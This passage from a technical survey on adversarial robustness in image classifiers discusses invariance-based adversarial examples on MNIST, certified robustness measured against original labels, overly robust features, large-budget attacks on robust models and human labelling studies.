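4. Mark the pixels where it differs from x by more than half the brightness range.
5. Sort the marked pixels into clusters with spectral clustering, a method that groups points by how closely they connect to one another.
6. Copy every possible combination of clusters into x, which gives a set of candidates.
7. Score each candidate with a generative network trained on digits, which estimates how plausible the picture is as a member of the new class, and keep a plausible one with few changes.

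In one example, an 8 and the nearest 3 differed in three clusters of pixels, which gave eight possible combinations of clusters to change. One combination left the image looking like an 8, another produced a 3 but added unnecessary pixels at the bottom, and a third produced a 3 with only the necessary change. On average, selecting clusters this way halved the number of altered pixels.

Step 7 relies on what a neural network has learned about how digits look. Because people label the final images, an error in the network can make an attempt fail but won't cause a failed attempt to be counted as a success.

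An L∞ limit applies to every pixel separately, so leaving some pixels alone saves nothing. The program instead blends x with an aligned digit x\* of another class by moving each pixel value as far towards x\* as the budget allows:

x′ = x + clip(x\* − x, −ε, ε)

Here, clip reduces any change larger than ε to ε. The researchers found that some pairs of classes blend more convincingly than others, so they chose the target classes in advance. For instance, they always moved a 1 towards a 7 or a 4.

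MNIST pixels are nearly all 0 or 1, where 1 is ink. If one digit is changed toward another with ε = 0.3, the new digit's strokes appear at a brightness of 0.3, while strokes that belong only to the old digit fade to 0.7. At ε = 0.4, the values are 0.4 and 0.6, so the old strokes are still slightly brighter. At ε = 0.5, both values are 0.5, so two different digits can become the same image, and no classifier can keep the original label for both.

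Tramèr and colleagues also altered digits by hand, using an image editor they built to enforce a limit on the perturbation. One of them edited 50 randomly chosen test digits, making whatever changes seemed to alter the class. A person editing by hand can draw a stroke that occurs in no training digit and see at once whether it works.

### How often people saw a new digit

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered and half a random mix of the altered ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the answers were the same new class. Everyone gave the same answer for 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% did for the other two, so ordinary disagreement about handwriting can't explain the results.

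| Limit on the perturbation | New class, automated | New class, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (successful changes had a median of 25 pixels) | 55% | no rate given |
| L∞ of 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Twenty-five pixels are about 3% of the image. Papernot and colleagues' attack on a network changed slightly more pixels but left nearly all of the digits readable.

The two results at an L∞ of 0.4 differ by 51 percentage points, even though both come from the same kind of human test. Using only the program, the researchers would have found that 63% of digits kept their class. The hand-edited pictures show that most of those digits probably had a class-changing perturbation within the budget that the program missed. Chance does not plausibly explain the difference, since with 44 successes out of 50, this editor's true success rate is very likely above 75%.

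Editing by hand made little difference at a budget of 0.3. It succeeded on 13 of 50 digits, which is statistically indistinguishable from 21 of 100 without it. Most digits may keep their class at that budget, or a more patient editor, or several editors competing, might have changed many more of them. The 26% success rate shows only that at least about a quarter of digits have a label-change distance of 0.3 or less.

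*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of this work, included only the automated attacks and tested L∞ only at 0.3, so it did not show how much the program missed. Its table gives the same success rates of 55% and 21%, but its text reports only 48 and 14 successes out of 100 under the 70% rule. The higher figures probably include pictures where the new class was only the most common answer, because the researchers used that looser rule to choose pictures for testing models, and their model results fit sets of 55 and 21 pictures. If so, the stricter rule lowers the L∞ rate by a third, from 21% to 14%.

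### What robust models answered

Tramèr and colleagues tested six models on the automatically generated pictures that people had assigned to a new class. Each percentage below is the share of those pictures to which the model gave the same new label as people.

| Model | L0 | L∞ of 0.3 | L∞ of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
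| Adversarially trained, L2 of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| L0-sparse | 38% | 19% | 27% |

ABS and Binary-ABS classify a digit by how well a generative model of each class can reproduce it. Binary-ABS first turns every pixel fully black or white. L0-sparse is a defence against changes to a few pixels. All six models labelled 99% of unaltered digits correctly. Some tests go beyond the robustness a model's designers claimed, such as testing a model trained against L2 perturbations on the L∞ images.

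The model trained at an L∞ of 0.3 scored 0% because it was trained to keep its answer within that budget. A model that did this perfectly would get every one of these pictures wrong, since they all lie within the budget and have a new human label. This model came close in the usual test, where it kept the original label for 92% of digits under a PGD attack at 0.3. Binary-ABS shows the same conflict at 0.4, with a robust accuracy of 60% in the usual test and 8% agreement with people here.

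Most models' labels matched people's more often at a perturbation size of 0.4 than at 0.3. This is because the comparison includes only images on which people had already changed their label, and a larger perturbation is more likely to change the model's label too.

The comparison with a standard model is less reliable than it looks in the table. In Jacobsen and colleagues' version, the standard model agreed with people on 54% of the L0 pictures, slightly less often than ABS and the model trained against L∞ perturbations. On the L∞ pictures it scored 0%, like nearly all the robust models. The L∞ percentages at 0.3 are also based on about 21 pictures, so 33% is seven pictures.

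Tramèr and colleagues provided better evidence by training models with the same architecture but different L∞ perturbation budgets, from 0 to 0.4. Models trained with larger budgets matched people's labels for the invariance examples less often, and agreement was already falling at budgets below 0.1. Training for L0 robustness gave the same pattern.

Training at 0.2 also made a model less responsive to the strokes that define a digit, even at perturbation sizes where it gained little protection against attacks. Under a PGD attack at 0.3, the model kept the original label for only 6% of digits. On invariance examples at 0.3 and above, it agreed with people less often than a standard model did.

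### A correct proof about the wrong label

Attacks can fail to find a model's errors, so some researchers train networks for which they can prove that no error exists within a budget. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, built on a method called interval bound propagation. Instead of a picture, it feeds the network a range for each pixel value, from x − ε to x + ε, and calculates the range of every number that the network could then produce. For a layer with weights W and offsets b, input ranges with midpoints c and half-widths r give outputs within

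Wc + b ± |W|r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. If the original class still beats every other class in the worst case at the last layer, no perturbation within the budget can change the label. The ranges are often wider than they need to be, so the method can fail to certify a picture that is in fact safe, but it never certifies an unsafe one.

Zhang and colleagues reported a verified error of 12.06% on MNIST at an L∞ of 0.4. Their network therefore provably keeps the original label for about 88% of test digits under any perturbation within that limit.

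Tramèr and colleagues ran this network on all 100 of their automated pictures at 0.4, including those that had failed to change people's answers. It gave the original test label for 96% of them but matched the human label for only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 hand-edited pictures, it matched the human label 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

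The network agreed with people on 63% of the automated pictures and 12% of the hand-edited ones, but these figures depend almost entirely on the pictures. People saw a new class in the other 37% and 88%, so any model that always gave the original label would have scored the same. Edits that changed the class more often would have lowered the score further without any change to the network.

The proof itself has no mistake. For at least 87% of test pictures x with label y, it establishes that

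f(x + Δ) = y for every Δ with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ 0.4

where f is the network's answer. The symbol y stands for the label of the unaltered digit, and human judgment of the altered one appears nowhere in the statement. The result becomes a guarantee of correct answers only with the further assumption that people would still say y for every x + Δ, and at 0.4 that assumption fails for most digits.

If the network keeps its label for 87% of digits and 88% of digits have a class-changing perturbation within the budget, then at least 87 + 88 − 100 = 75% of digits fall into both groups. For each of these digits, the network is provably wrong by human standards on some picture within the budget. It therefore answers correctly throughout the budget for at most about 25% of digits, though this estimate relies on a small sample of hand-edited pictures.

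Researchers still compete on certified accuracy against the original labels. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared six methods on MNIST at an L∞ of 0.3, and all of them certified between 93.4% and 93.98% of test digits. But about 26% of digits can change class within that budget, so a classifier that always agreed with people would have a certified accuracy of at most about 74%. All six methods already exceed that limit, so a further gain need not bring a network closer to human judgment. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retuned several certified training methods and found that recent progress was much smaller than earlier papers suggested, especially at larger budgets. They also measured progress against the original labels.

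### How a model can be too robust and still pass its tests

A network can ignore changes that matter to people and still label 98% or 99% of ordinary test digits correctly, partly because the dataset contains few pictures between the classes. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large dataset of that kind might contain none of their invariance examples, so a network might incur no penalty for getting them wrong.

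*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) puts the L∞ distance between the nearest MNIST training digits of different classes at about 0.737, so the point halfway between them is about 0.37 from each. No image is therefore within 0.3 of two training digits from different classes, and training with that perturbation budget never requires two labels for the same image. People do, however, assign some images within that budget to a different class. At 0.4, the requirements conflict for the closest pairs, but a network can fail on those few and still satisfy the rest.

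That explains how a network can fit its training data. To also do well on new digits, it needs a property of the images that predicts the class in the dataset and survives large perturbations, but that people don't use to decide the class. Tramèr and colleagues call this an overly robust feature and show how one can arise in a simple artificial task.

Each input in the task is a list of d + 2 numbers, and the hidden class z is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

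- x₁ is always z/2, and the correct label is its sign.
- x₂ is either z or −z, and equals z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2.
- Each of the other d numbers is random, with mean z/√d and variance k.

The constant k controls how reliable the other, incidental features are. In the real world k is large, and with k = 100, x₂ matches the class only 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. But people who assemble a dataset discard odd cases, which makes these features more reliable in the dataset than in the real world. The model represents this by setting k = 1 + α for a small α. With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the class about 95.5% of the time.

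A classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ is right for at least 95% of the dataset (leaving aside a little random labelling error that the model also includes). Because x₂ is always 1 or −1, no perturbation below 1 can change its sign, so the classifier's robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.99 is still at least 95% by the usual measure. But x₁ is only 0.5 away from zero, so an attacker who moves it slightly further than that can change the correct label of any input without changing the classifier's prediction. If attackers may change the correct label, the classifier's robust accuracy at the same budget is zero.

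A standard classifier fails in the opposite way. The most accurate one on this dataset uses all the numbers, including the d weak ones, to which it gives weights of around 1/√d. Shifting each of those by a small amount proportional to 1/√d changes the weighted sum by a fixed amount, since d × (1/√d) × (1/√d) = 1. When d is large, a tiny perturbation is therefore enough to change its answer, though x₁ has barely moved. (The labelling error is in the model for this reason. Without it, a classifier could get a perfect score from x₁ alone.)

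Tramèr and colleagues propose the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as an example of an overly robust feature in MNIST. This count probably has little to do with whether a digit in ordinary handwriting is an 8, but it predicts 8s fairly well in this dataset. It also barely changes under an L∞ perturbation of 0.4, because nearly all pixels are close to 0 or 1. Jacobsen and colleagues give a more visible example, a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white using a threshold of 0.5. This step alone makes it resistant to almost any L∞ perturbation below 0.5. But it also erases a faint grey stroke that a person can see turns a 1 into a 4, so the two images become identical.

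The artificial task only proves that such classifiers are possible. The certified network is stronger evidence that overly robust features exist in real data, because it does well on test digits even though its predictions provably stay the same under changes of 0.4. This result doesn't show which features the network uses.

A classifier can be too stable in some directions and too sensitive in others. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this with two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. A point's class is the sphere it lies on, so the correct label can be computed and the L2 label-change distance is exactly 0.3. Their classifier measured a point's distance from the centre but ignored 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it was still almost 100% accurate on test points. Changing only the ignored coordinates moved any inner point to the outer sphere without changing the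 classifier's answer. Moving an outer point along its own sphere, so that more of its length fell in the ignored coordinates, made the classifier call it an inner point. Testing with only one of these attacks would have missed the other kind of error.

### Training on pictures that have changed class

If overly robust features are the cause, training should make them less useful. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an attacker who rotated and shifted each digit slightly before adding an L∞ perturbation. A moved digit can lie close to a digit of another class, so it is harder for a network to keep every original label at a large budget. Robust accuracy did fall as the budget grew, and the networks' labels for invariance examples matched people's labels more often than those of networks trained without the movements. But the networks trained at large budgets still matched people's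 labels less often than a standard model did.

In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on altered digits. They made 500 with the automated attack, asked ten people to label them, and used the most common answer as the label for each. They then tested the networks on 100 hand-made examples from the earlier study.

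| Training | Unaltered digits | Original label under PGD at 0.3 | Human label on hand-made examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Standard, then invariance examples | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance examples | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Standard, then both kinds together | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

No method beat the standard model on the hand-made examples. Training on both kinds of altered digits gave the best compromise when invariance examples made up between 43% and 90% of all attacks. Outside that range, either the adversarially trained or the standard network did better. The mixed training was also unstable. At one point it scored 87% and 76% on the two kinds of attack, but choosing that point by its test scores would overstate the method's performance.

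When Rauter and colleagues used labels from the attack program instead of from people, a standard network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9%. The program's L∞ attack changed people's answers less than half the time, so we can't assume that an image it produces has a new class or that it has kept the old one. The study used only 500 training examples, one small network and one dataset, so it can't show how well the approach might work at a larger scale.

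### Photographs and the objection to MNIST

One fair objection is that MNIST is unusual. Jacobsen and colleagues call it a poor choice for most research on adversarial examples because its pixels are nearly binary and its classes are mostly well separated. They chose it because it was the only dataset on which models already withstood large perturbations, and a model can't be too robust at a perturbation size where it still fails most of the time.

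That was a good reason to look at MNIST first, but it limits how far the numbers apply to other datasets. An L∞ perturbation of 0.3 is 76.5/255, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the MNIST results are not evidence that 8/255 is too large for photographs. They do show that robust accuracy can keep rising after the budget exceeds the distance at which people change the label, and the same reasoning applies to any dataset.

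For ImageNet, both versions of the study replaced an object in photographs, as in the goldfinch and hermit crab edits, which had L2 changes of 19 and 22. Jacobsen and colleagues replaced a tennis ball with a strawberry, an L2 change of 23.2, and showed that noise with a larger L2 of 24.3 was almost invisible on the same photograph. They admit that this case is ambiguous because the picture contains two objects. The researchers judged all these edits by eye and did not test them on human participants.

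Tramèr and colleagues argue that the same thing must happen in any dataset with small objects, since covering a small object takes only a small L2 change. This is right in principle, but only tiny objects could be covered within common budgets. If a replacement changes each value by about 0.3, an L2 of 6 is enough for only about 130 pixels of a photograph, a patch less than 12 pixels square. An L∞ limit of 4/255 rules out such replacements because no value can change by 0.3. For L∞, Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 example from Co and colleagues in which a patterned perturbation of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget, made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, another ImageNet class.

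Later work has found large, obvious changes to photographs that models ignore. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, moved one photograph towards another in small steps. At each step they removed the part of the movement that would most affect the network's confidence in the original class, and added a slight correction to keep that confidence high. A goose turned into what looked like a Scottish terrier, while the network remained confident that it was a goose. This worked on both standard and robust networks. But each final picture was almost indistinguishable from the second photograph, so the perturbation was about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures. The method also uses the network's gradient at every step, so it finds that network's blind spots and not the smallest perturbation that changes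 the label people give.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared people with robust ImageNet models. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which led two robust models to choose different classes, such as a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. Each of the four models matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures generated to make it disagree with another model, while the majority answer of other people matched those choices 85% to 87% of the time.

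The models had to average 50%, because whenever two models give opposite answers, exactly one matches the person. It is more informative that no model did clearly better than the others, and that models can give opposite answers on pictures that people largely agree about. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. These agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% between one person and another. So robust models of photographs also place class boundaries differently from people. But the pictures were not perturbed versions of any original, and the study gives no distance at which a label changes.

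The same mismatch can occur outside image recognition. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) defines "over-robustness" for programs that classify the points of a network, such as papers linked by citations. A reference classifier replaces human judgment, and a program is over-robust if its answer stays the same when the reference classifier's answer changes.

None of these studies measures the smallest perturbation that changes the class of an ordinary photograph. The method that worked for digits is little help because two photographs of different animals differ almost everywhere, while two aligned digits may differ in only a few strokes. Blending one photograph into the other within 8/255 would add at most a faint trace of the second animal. Tramèr and colleagues suggest a more promising guide for photographs, which is to use attacks on models trained to resist very small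 perturbations. Other researchers had already used such attacks to blend one CIFAR-10 class into another at 32/255.

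## Finding class-changing perturbations with large-budget attacks on robust models

Attacking a robust model makes better use of a small perturbation budget than blending two photographs, because the attack uses the model's gradient to find the pixel changes that most increase the score for another class. If the model relies on roughly the same parts of a picture as people do, the attack adds visible parts of the new class, such as a zebra's stripes. The same attack on a standard model usually adds what looks like noise.

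Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, showed this difference by displaying the gradients as images. They saw no pattern in the gradients of standard models, but those of robust models followed edges and other visible parts of the object. The only processing they did was to rescale the values and clip the extremes for display.

### Why robust training changes what an attack draws

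Tsipras and colleagues explain the difference with an artificial task, which a small example can illustrate. Every input belongs to class A or class B and has 101 features. One strong feature averages 1 in class A and −1 in class B. The other hundred are weak, averaging 0.1 in class A and −0.1 in class B. A classifier adds up all the values and answers A if the total is positive. For a typical member of class A, the total is

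1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11

An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.2 lowers every value by 0.2, which gives

0.8 + 100 × (−0.1) = −9.2

The classifier now predicts class B. The attack has reversed every weak feature, but the strong feature is still 0.8 and clearly indicates class A, so someone who judges by the strong feature sees almost no difference.

A robust classifier for this task uses only the strong feature. At a budget of 0.2 it still predicts class A, and an attacker has to lower the strong feature by more than 1 to change the prediction to class B. After a change that large, a person who judges by the same feature also sees class B.

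Standard training uses the weak features because together they can be very accurate. In Tsipras and colleagues' task, each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1, so one with a mean of 0.1 indicates the right class only 54% of the time. The average of a hundred such features is right 84% of the time, and the average of nine hundred is right 99.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature. Reversing all nine hundred weak features cuts the accuracy of their average to 0.1%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that in this task, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19% when the attack budget is large enough to reverse the weak features.

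In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) apply the task to human labels by assuming that people judge by the strong feature. They conclude that attacks on a standard model don't change the human label, while attacks on a robust model change the features that determine it. But with a budget of 0.2, an attack on the robust classifier only lowers the strong feature to 0.8, which changes neither the classifier's answer nor a person's. The attacker needs a much larger budget to change the class.

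The assumption about people can also fail. In Tramèr and colleagues' artificial task, the most robust feature had little to do with the correct label. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) describes what looks like a real case. A model trained to distinguish horses from zebras under L∞ perturbations seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and an attack meant to turn zebras into horses didn't work as expected.

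The arithmetic is also specific to L∞. Lowering a hundred weak features by 0.1 each has an L2 length of √(100 × 0.01) = 1, the same as lowering the strong feature from 1 to 0. Training with an L2 budget would therefore do little to favor the strong feature in this example. The argument can explain L2-robust models, which produced many of the best-known pictures, only if there are weak features that are accurate together even though their combined difference between classes has a short L2 length.

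Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) give a more general reason in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. Small perturbations don't change people's answers, so training a model to keep its answers the same under them steers it away from many features that people don't use. This makes the model more likely to agree with people but doesn't guarantee it.

### How to run the attack

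The attack is PGD with a robust model and a larger budget than usual:

1. Choose a robust model trained on the same kind of picture.
2. Choose a target class, or only drive the model away from the original class.
3. Choose the norm and the attack budget, which is usually several times the budget used in training.
4. Run PGD from the original picture, keeping pixel values between 0 and 1.
5. Save the result and measure the perturbation, which may be smaller than the budget.

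For a target class t and an L2 limit, one step is

x ← Π[x − α · ∇L(x, t) / ‖∇L(x, t)‖₂]

where L(x, t) is the loss for the target class. Dividing by the gradient's length makes every step α long before projection.

The perturbations an attack produces depend on the model's training budget. Attacking a model trained without perturbations produces noise, but a modest training budget is often enough to produce recognisable features. Santurkar and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models at L2 budgets of 0.5 and 1 and got almost the same results. A much larger training budget can give worse results. Tramèr and colleagues' digit models became less responsive to strokes that people use to identify digits. In Gaziv and colleagues' human tests, perturbations from a model trained at a budget of 10 disrupted people's answers less efficiently than those from a model trained at 3.

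An untargeted attack may make the image look like whichever class the model most easily confuses with the original, or it may damage the object without making it look like anything else. A targeted attack directs all the changes towards one other class, which suits the search for a label-change distance. Some targets may need smaller changes than others, so a thorough tester attacks towards each one. Gaziv and colleagues made eight targeted versions of each photograph, one for each of the other animal categories. Doing the same for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, would require 999 versions of each image.

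The norm determines how the attack can distribute the change. An L∞ step moves almost every pixel value by the same amount, including those in the background, while an L2 budget lets the attack concentrate the change on one object.

The attack budget limits how much of the new class can appear. A small one may allow a change of texture, while a very large one allows a different picture altogether. Researchers have used a wide range:

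| Study | Pictures and norm | Training budget | Attack budget | Largest root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ | 0.3 | 0.3 | 76.5/255 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ | 4/255 | 0.125 | 32/255 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 22/255 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, L2 | 1 | 40 | 26/255 |
| Santurkar and colleagues | ImageNet, L2 | 3 | 60 | 39/255 |
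| Santurkar and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, L2 | 3.5 | 300 | 197/255 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's thousand classes into broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". The budget of 300 hardly restricts the attack, since two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically only 130 apart. An image of a new class that the attack produces at that budget shows what the model has learned about the class, but almost nothing about how near the class is to the original photograph.

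The number of steps matters because the gradient changes as the picture changes, so later steps can develop a shape that earlier ones began. The steps must also be long enough in total to reach the budget. In their horse and zebra experiments, Santurkar and colleagues list 80 steps of 0.5 and a budget of 60. If each step had a length of 0.5, the attack could move the image a distance of at most 40, so the budget had no effect.

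Stopping an attack once the model reaches a fixed confidence in the new class can be misleading. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that robust networks are typically 60% to 70% confident on CIFAR-10 test pictures they label correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident. Requiring 90% confidence from a robust network would therefore alter the picture until the network is more confident in it than in most real photographs of the class.

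### The early results of 2018 and 2019

Tsipras and colleagues attacked standard and robust models without choosing a target class. The perturbed images for standard models looked to them like noisy versions of the originals. Those for robust models showed clear features of another class and often looked like examples of it.

For CIFAR-10, their settings list an L∞ attack budget of 0.125 (almost exactly 32/255), far above the usual test budget, against a model trained at 4/255. Tramèr and colleagues cite these class-changing perturbations as a possible guide for photographs. The caption to the main pictures instead describes an L2 limit, which the settings give as 4.7, about nine times the leaderboard's L2 budget.

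Tsipras and colleagues accepted that perturbations this large could change an image's true class, and wrote that training against them would be impossible. They described their attack budgets as much larger than the training budgets, but for MNIST under L∞ both were 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues later edited digits by hand within that same budget and changed the label people gave to 26% of them.

They also made intermediate pictures by adding only part of the final perturbation:

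x(s) = x + sΔ, with s between 0 and 1

As s increased, the original class turned smoothly into the new one. A tester can therefore scale one perturbation to get a series of sizes. For example, halving a 32/255 perturbation gives one of size 16/255. But the halved perturbation may not be the most effective one of that size. If people still see the original class, a new attack with a budget of 16/255 might change what they see.

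Santurkar and colleagues used targeted attacks to generate and edit images. To generate an image of a chosen class, they started from a randomly sampled, blurry image with the average colours and layout of that class, then changed it by an L2 distance of up to 40. Their ImageNet model was only 45% accurate, but they judged the results diverse and realistic. A similar attack turned apples into oranges and summer scenes into winter ones, mostly by changing colour and texture. They showed randomly selected examples, which makes it less likely that the successes were rare.

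Santurkar and colleagues' measurements of picture quality show why a second neural network can't replace human judges. The Inception Score is high when a network labels a set of pictures confidently and the labels vary. Their ImageNet pictures scored 259, higher than the 233 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. But the pictures did worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated pictures with real ones and is lower for better pictures, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4. The researchers explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so a network's confidence in them is weak evidence of quality.

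Engstrom and colleagues tried to match one particular picture instead of a class. They took the values in a network's last layer before its final answer, written R(x), and looked for a perturbation of picture x₁ that would bring these values close to those of a very different picture x₂:

minimise ‖R(x₁ + Δ) − R(x₂)‖₂

With a standard model, they could nearly match x₂'s values without visibly changing x₁. With a robust model, doing so made x₁ look like x₂. When they then limited the L2 size of the perturbation, the robust model's values stayed far from x₂'s until the limit was much larger than the training budget, but some recognisable features of x₂ appeared even under small limits. Features of another image can therefore appear well before a person would change the label.

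They could also add a single feature, such as stripes, by raising one value in R(x) until it exceeded all the others. Stopping there usually preserved the rest of the picture. Adding a visible feature does not necessarily change the label, since an animal given stripes may still belong to its original class.

### Different attacks at the same budget

Addepalli and colleagues compared attacks on CIFAR-10 at several L∞ budgets. At 8/255, they judged the changes imperceptible even when the attack used a robust model. At 16/255, gradient attacks on robust models began to add features of other classes. In one example, a frog looks partly like a deer. At 32/255, such attacks clearly changed the images and, in many cases, the class the researchers saw in them.

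Other attacks at 16/255 left the original class visible. Attacks on standard models added noise, as in the earlier work. The Square attack, which doesn't use gradients, also added noise. It makes random changes in square patches and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error, using 5,000 queries per picture in this study. Addepalli and colleagues also tried RayS, which needs only the model's final labels. It used 10,000 queries, was weaker, and also left the class visible.

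The Square attack still lowered the accuracy of one robust model, trained at 8/255, from 80.5% on unaltered pictures to 28.5% at 16/255. A gradient attack at the same budget lowered it to 19.7%. If Addepalli and colleagues are right that Square perturbations preserve the class, most of the model's errors at this budget don't require a change in the class people see. Fooling a robust model is therefore a poor test of whether the human label has changed.

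They attribute the difference to the lack of gradients, but gradients alone don't explain it. They also ran gradient attacks on a robust model with a penalty for increasing LPIPS, the network-based distance described earlier. The perturbations became less smooth and the pictures looked like the originals again, even at 24/255 and 32/255. The new class appeared only when the attack followed the robust model's gradient without the penalty. With a stronger penalty, the attack was too weak to fool the model.

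At 16/255, people might therefore see a noisy frog or part of a deer, depending on the attack. A tester who examined only Square perturbations would probably overestimate how large a perturbation can be before people change the label. Addepalli and colleagues also noticed that low-contrast images changed class at smaller budgets than high-contrast ones.

### Recognisable gradients in later work

*Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) trained a robust classifier and used its gradients to steer a diffusion model, which makes pictures by gradually removing noise, towards a chosen class. It used a robust classifier because a standard classifier's gradients tend to make meaningless changes. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) uses adversarial training for the same purpose in a newer kind of generator. It cites a 2021 proof by Srinivas and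 Fleuret that a standard classifier's gradients can be altered arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Adversarial training removes some of this freedom, because the attacks it trains against depend on the gradients.

Pictures from such systems are weaker evidence about label changes than those from Tsipras and colleagues. The generator has itself learned what natural images look like, so a convincing picture doesn't show how much the classifier contributed. The systems also generate new pictures, which needn't be close to an existing one.

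*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that use a model to reconstruct pictures like those it was trained on. Among the models tested, the more robust ones generally had gradients with more recognisable structure. The paper draws on a geometric explanation from Srinivas and colleagues (2023). Most directions of pixel change make a photograph look unnatural, and only a few lead towards other natural pictures. If a model's output barely changes in the unnatural directions, its gradient must lie mostly in the natural ones. Srinivas and colleagues show that these two properties are equivalent for an ideal classifier, which makes the best possible use of the data. Other work has found that training a model directly to have recognisable gradients can make it more robust.

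*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) trains a single model to classify pictures, resist perturbations and generate new images, with the aim of reducing the trade-offs between these abilities.

Models without robust training can also produce recognisable pictures. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) obtained high-quality pictures from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without any extra training, although Santurkar and colleagues had described the property as unique to robust classifiers. They built each picture by jointly optimising components at many resolutions, from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 pixels. A change at the coarsest resolution affects the whole picture, so the method favours broad shapes over fine noise. The noise in ordinary attacks on standard models therefore comes partly from how the attack searches. Fort and Whitaker were making pictures, so their results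 don't show whether the method can change a photograph's class within a small budget.

### What inspecting the pictures can establish

In all the comparisons of attacked pictures described here, from Tsipras and colleagues to Addepalli and colleagues, the researchers judged the images themselves. Their examples are good evidence that target features can appear, but they don't show what share of pictures people would assign to a new class at a given budget. Finding a threshold would require measuring that share at several budgets. At 32/255, Addepalli and colleagues' "in many cases" could mean a third of pictures or nearly all of them.

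The researchers also knew the original class and often the target. Someone who knows that an attack targeted "deer" may see a deer in a blurred frog, while an uninformed observer might answer "frog", "deer" or neither. Only the answer "deer" would show that the frog's label-change distance is at most 16/255. In a later analysis, Addepalli and colleagues classified attacks as class-changing if they came from a robust model and class-preserving if from a standard one. This assumes that people would see a class change in the first group but not in the second, which human answers would have to confirm.

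A model's boundary between classes may also differ from people's even if its perturbations contain recognisable features. Reznik and colleagues point out that a model's perturbations can affect people even if its definition of a class only partly matches theirs. They describe a 2020 experiment in which Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte changed the pixels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images so that pairs of models classified them differently. When one model was robust and the other standard, people's judgements tended to match the robust model's. When both were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the images, even though the models classified them with high confidence.

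## Testing perturbations from robust models on people

A fair test of perturbed images needs participants who know neither the target class nor the original image. The first such tests with photographs used perturbations made to fool ordinary classifiers and found small shifts in people's answers. A 2023 experiment used perturbations made to fool robust models and found shifts large enough to suggest that many of the images had changed class.

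### Errors on briefly shown photographs

Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks at once because they expected a perturbation that fools many networks to be more likely to affect people too. They also put a blurring layer in front of each network to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of gaze. Without this layer, an attack might rely on fine detail that people can't see.

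The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of a random black-and-white pattern. They then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. The attack had an L∞ budget of 32/255 and pushed each picture towards the other class in its pair. Control pictures carried the same perturbation flipped upside down, so it had the same size and texture but no longer lined up with the object. On two networks that the attack hadn't used, the upright perturbations fooled the network in 57% to 89% of cases, depending on the class and the test, while the flipped ones changed its answer less than 1.5% of the time.

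People also made more mistakes with upright perturbations than with flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023) and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Accuracy was lower with upright perturbations in only 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for every pair of classes they worked on.

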